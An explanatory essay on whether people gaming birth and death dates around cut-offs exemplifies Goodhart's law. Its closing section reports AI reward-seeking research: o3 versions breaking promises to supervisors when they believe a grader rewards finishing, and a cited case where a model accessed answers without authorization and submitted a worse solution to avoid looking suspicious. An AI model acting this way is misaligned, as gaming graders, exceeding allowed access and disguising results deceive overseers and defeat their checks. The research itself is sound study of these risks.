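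The most obvious difference is sample size: Dickert-Conlin and Chandra had 170 births, while LaLumia and colleagues had 819,850. With 170 births, chance can easily move the December share by four percentage points. Only a very large estimate could be statistically significant, so a significant estimate is likely to be too high. Dickert-Conlin and Chandra also had to work out each family's tax saving from survey answers, whereas LaLumia and colleagues used tax returns.

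Income might also explain part of the gap. In the 1980s the tax value of a child generally rose with income, and richer parents, who more often have private insurance, may have more say over when doctors deliver. Dickert-Conlin and Chandra could control for income only in a simple way, so they may have mistaken some of the effect of income for an effect of tax. LaLumia and colleagues tested this by applying the tax rules of 1979 to 1993 to the families in their own data. The estimate stayed small, which suggests that income was not the main reason for the gap.

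A one-percentage-point rise in December's share of births in a two-week window means that about 2% of early January births moved. In Australia, parents moved 6% of a fortnight's births for A$780 in 2006. The American incentive is harder to notice because it is part of the tax code, and about 5% of parents who filed a return after a late-December birth failed to claim the child. Parents also need a doctor's cooperation, and low-income families, who often have the most to gain, seem less able to get it. The response was about twice as strong among families with incomes above $100,000 and among mothers who already had a child. Many of those mothers would have been planning a repeat caesarean, so they could change the date with little trouble.

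### More babies or the same babies later

When Treasurer Peter Costello announced the Australian bonus, he joked that parents should have "one for the country". The thousand births that moved in 2004 do not show whether any parents did so. Leigh made this point in a comment under a blog post by skirchner (2006), *Small Incentives Matter*, adding that any effect on the birth rate would appear only from about mid-February 2005, nine months after the announcement.

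Births did rise afterwards. Martin reported in 2006 that more Australians had conceived in the winter after the announcement than at any time in the previous ten years. That is a raw count, which also grows with the number of women of childbearing age. *The impact of the Baby Bonus payment in New South Wales* adjusts for this by dividing births by the number of women aged 15 to 44. The state's rate rose after 2004, mainly through third and later children. Only the final size of these families can show whether the parents had more children than they otherwise would have or had them sooner than planned.

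Lattimore and Pobke (2008), whom Sakata cites, calculated that the bonus covered only about 1% of the cost of raising a first child to the age of 21, which is a reason to expect a modest effect on the number of births. In Spain, however, González (2013) found that introducing the €2,500 payment increased births. Australia has roughly 250,000 births a year, so a lasting rise of even 1% would mean about 2,500 more births annually, over twice the number that moved in 2004. Such a rise would be much harder to attribute to the bonus than the 2004 shift, because the extra births would be spread over the year and mixed with the effects of other changes in family life and the economy.

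## Whether these cases are examples of Goodhart's law

People who draw a general lesson from the shifted births and deaths rely on an argument like this:

1. Dates of birth and death are among the hardest measures to game.
2. People moved them anyway when money depended on them.
3. So people will game softer measures too, once money depends on those.

No published work on Goodhart's law, metrics or AI appears to make this argument from either of the two best-known studies. The closest is a 2002 column in The Harvard Crimson, *Death and Taxes*, which cites Kopczuk and Slemrod to show that people respond to incentives. That is a weaker claim, since people can respond to an incentive without making any measure less reliable. Eggers (2008), in *Gans and Leigh on the "Baby Bump"*, took the Australian study as a warning about a research method.

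The weak point of the argument is that a measure can be softer than a date of birth and still be harder to game. A date of birth is hard to falsify, but a hospital can easily move a planned caesarean by three days. The rule is also completely clear, so parents know which dates bring the payment and that a difference of one day is enough. A supervisor's opinion of an employee is much softer than a date, but the employee may have no idea how to change it. Manheim lists human judgement among the things that may reduce gaming, along with keeping the measure secret and choosing it after people have acted. Sweden's backdated tax waiver worked in the last of these ways, and deaths did not dip before it.

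### What the date was for

In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure is a proxy for something else that people care about, as an exam score is for learning. The cut-off date for the baby bonus wasn't a proxy, because the payment had to start on some day and a baby postponed from June to July fully met the condition. With about 250,000 births a year, paying the parents of the 1,167 babies whose births were moved added less than 0.5% to the cost of a year's bonuses.

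*Child Health and Parental Responses to an Unconditional Cash Transfer at Birth* (de Gendre, Lynch and colleagues, 2023) says the main aim of the bonus was to raise fertility. If ministers had judged it by whether births rose in July 2004, the postponed births would have made it look like an immediate success. This would be a clear case of Goodhart's law only if someone had used the July count to judge the bonus.

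Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give a more exact test. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it. They distinguish four types:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks lucky noise.
- Extremal: the proxy tracked the goal in ordinary conditions, but selection pushes it into a range where it no longer does.
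- Causal: the regulator intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, break the link.

Births and deaths around a cut-off belong with the adversarial type, and specifically with what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. In the (possibly untrue) story behind the name, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. They write the change in a person's motives as

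$$G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R$$

where $G_{A_0}$ is what the person wanted before the incentive, $M_R$ is the regulator's metric, and $G_{A_R}$ is what the person wants afterwards. For an Australian parent in June 2004, $G_{A_0}$ might be a safe birth at a convenient time, and $M_R$ adds A$3,000 if the date is 1 July or later. The parent then looks for something that affects the metric and that the regulator had treated as fixed. Here that was the hospital's operating list.

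A falsified date of death achieves the same result through what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, which means setting the metric directly and changing nothing else. It also clearly meets their definition, because the tax authority wants to know when the person died and uses the death certificate as a proxy, but the certificate now gives the wrong date.

A postponed birth fits Goodhart's law less well. The birth certificate is accurate, and the government only wanted to know whether the baby was born on or after 1 July. The date has lost some information, such as when the baby would have been born without the bonus, but nobody in the tax office needed it. Whether this counts as a Goodhart effect depends on whether anyone else relied on that information, as researchers did.

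### The damage to regression discontinuity

Regression discontinuity is a research method that compares cases just before and just after a cut-off, on the assumption that nobody chose which side they fell on. The baby bonus seems well suited to this method. Under that assumption, babies born on 30 June and 1 July 2004 should be alike except that only the parents of those born on 1 July received A$3,000, so any later difference between the children should be due to the money.

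Postponed births violate the assumption. Eggers suggests that parents who delayed a birth past the cut-off may have needed the money more, had more influence with their doctors or followed politics more closely. Deutscher and Breunig call the bonus a classic case where the method would not isolate the policy's effect.

Suppose that one in ten of the babies due in late June is born in early July instead, and that these children would have scored 0.3 standard deviations above average at school regardless of the bonus. The move would lower the June average by about 0.033 standard deviations and raise the July average by about 0.027. The bonus would then seem to improve scores by 0.06 standard deviations even if it had no effect. Deutscher and Breunig were looking for much smaller effects. They could rule out a gain equivalent to moving up one place in a class of 200, which is about 0.013 standard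 deviations for a middling pupil.

They got that precision by leaving out everyone born within a fortnight of 1 July. They compared the remaining children with those born at the same times of year in 2003 and 2005, and found that the money had no overall effect on test scores in the third year of school. They found the same when they left out a full month on each side.

De Gendre and colleagues used a "donut" design that left out only seven days on each side of 1 July. They estimate that in South Australia 49 births, or 14% of those expected in the last week of June, moved to the first week of July. Leaving out seven days removed most of these births and kept the same mix of weekdays and weekends on both sides. They found that babies whose parents received the bonus used about 0.1 standard deviations less hospital care in their first year. Any births that moved further would remain in the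 sample, but the finding also held with gaps of up to 15 days.

These repairs give up some of the method's credibility, which comes from comparing babies born a day apart. A donut design compares babies born at least two weeks apart and fills in the gap with a fitted line. Across all the checks that de Gendre and colleagues ran, the estimated fall in hospital use ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 standard deviations. Eggers, who had proposed comparing babies born at least three weeks before and after the cut-off, thought the loss was small because a child's exact birthday matters little for most outcomes.

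So the date of birth stopped being a good measure for this purpose, but only for births within a few weeks of one day. Strathern's phrase that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" suggests a much more permanent change.

### A soft measure under the same tax

Escobar used Swedish dates of death to measure how much heirs under-reported estates. People who died just before the 2004 repeal of the inheritance tax for spouses should have been as rich as those who died just after it, but their reported estates were about 17% smaller, so their heirs probably hid part of the wealth. Escobar estimates that under-reporting cost the government up to 55% of the revenue from the tax.

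The later estates would also be larger, even with no under-reporting, if rich people held on until January or their families misdated their deaths to January. Escobar tested for this by using earlier records to compare the wealth, education and age of people who died before and after the cut-off, and found no significant jump. Dropping deaths in the two weeks before the repeal and the week after it made the estimate less precise but hardly changed it. The main estimate rests on 8,908 deaths, so the ten or so that may have been shifted past New Year's Eve could not plausibly account for a 17% gap.

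Escobar's results are better evidence than the shifted dates that people game soft measures more than hard ones, because they don't require an inference from hard measures to soft ones. The same families faced the same tax, and could reduce it by shifting a date or through a valuation they wrote themselves. Perhaps ten deaths moved, while the valuations may have cost the government half the revenue from the tax.

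### When deaths are the target

In China, officials have been judged directly on the number of deaths. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied a programme that began in 2004 and gave each province "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident. Exceeding a ceiling could harm an official's chances of promotion. They found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceilings, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures.

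The Chinese case is much closer to the popular version of Goodhart's law than anything in Australia or Sweden. The count was a proxy for safety, and the officials it was meant to judge could influence it. A death in a Chinese mine is as hard a fact as one in a Stockholm hospital, but it enters the official count only if someone classifies it as a mining accident. Some of the response may have been real, since an official close to the ceiling in December could also shut a dangerous mine. Reported accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives, so a target that people manipulate can still do some good.

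### Births around midnight

The argument also depends on people gaming dates fairly reliably when money is at stake, and in California they mostly didn't. Insurers there paid for a set number of nights after a birth, counted by midnights, so a baby born at 12:05 a.m. had almost a full extra day of covered care compared with one born at 11:55 p.m. In *After Midnight*, Almond and Doyle (2008) examined all Californian births from 1991 to 2002, using data that included the minute of birth.

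Hospitals recorded 153,180 births in the hour before midnight and 147,113 in the hour after it, a difference of 4%. Births were already falling during the evening, by 3% between the previous two hours, and they fell by less than 0.5% between the first and second hours after midnight. Even if births would otherwise have fallen by only 0.5% at midnight, staff could have produced the difference by moving fewer than 2% of the later hour's births to the earlier hour. Recorded births spike at 12:01 a.m., but they spike similarly at 11 p.m., probably because staff often round the time to the hour.

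Conflicting interests may explain the lack of manipulation. Patients and insurers gain from a birth after midnight, while the hospital gains from one before it. The doctor who records the time may gain little either way.

New Year's Eve is the exception. Births in these two hours leaned towards 1 January, even though a December birth saves tax. In 2000, 72% of them fell after midnight, the highest share on any night in the data. Five of the eleven New Years were among the 100 nights with the highest shares, out of nearly 4,400, when usually none would be there by chance. Almond and Doyle suggest that people wanted the first baby of the year. If so, staff or parents could influence the minute of birth, or at least the record of it, when they cared enough, and the billing rule apparently wasn't enough of a reason on ordinary nights.

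Anyone collecting examples of gaming would probably miss this result, because it is a preliminary check in a paper about the length of hospital stays, whereas a record number of births on one day can be the subject of a whole paper. Published cases therefore probably overstate how often people game dates. The missing cases are also a biased sample, because researchers who use regression discontinuity look for cut-offs that nobody has manipulated, and their tests can miss small shifts. A fair estimate would start with cut-offs chosen by the amount of money at stake, before anyone had looked at the counts.

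### Graders and AI models

The nearest equivalent in AI is specification gaming, which *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes as a system following the letter of its instructions but not the intent. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not consider adversarial Goodhart effects because its models were too weak to manipulate their proxy, but it warned that this could change.

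Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, have since measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that forced it to choose between finishing and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

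| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% is close to its normal behaviour. Its behaviour changed much more when it learned that honesty was rewarded. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

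The design resembles a cut-off date, since the copies differ mainly in which behaviour they expect to be rewarded for. It avoids the problem Eggers raised, because the researchers decided which copy received which documents. The experiment also provides direct evidence about AI models, which the births and deaths can't.

The comparison partly holds, because parents and models both responded to the rule as written and could change either the event or the record. A model can earn a high score by writing code that works or by cheating the tests, much as a hospital can postpone an operation or record the wrong date. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", which is similar to falsifying a certificate and making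 sure it is believable.

However, a doctor can delay a birth by days at most, and parents have to weigh the bonus against their child's health. No comparable physical limit stops a program from passing its tests without doing its job. Parents understood what the bonus was for, but this doesn't clearly set them apart from a machine following a literal rule. The written reasoning of the late version of o3 sometimes included the conflict between what was intended and what the grader would reward, and the model still did what, according to that reasoning, the grader rewarded.

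Repetition may be the most important difference. Each Australian family faced the 1 July 2004 cutoff only once, so it had no chance to practise. Reinforcement learning trains a model on graded tasks over and over and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including any habit of working out what the grader rewards. In o3, the gap between the two sets of documents grew almost fivefold from the early version to the late one.
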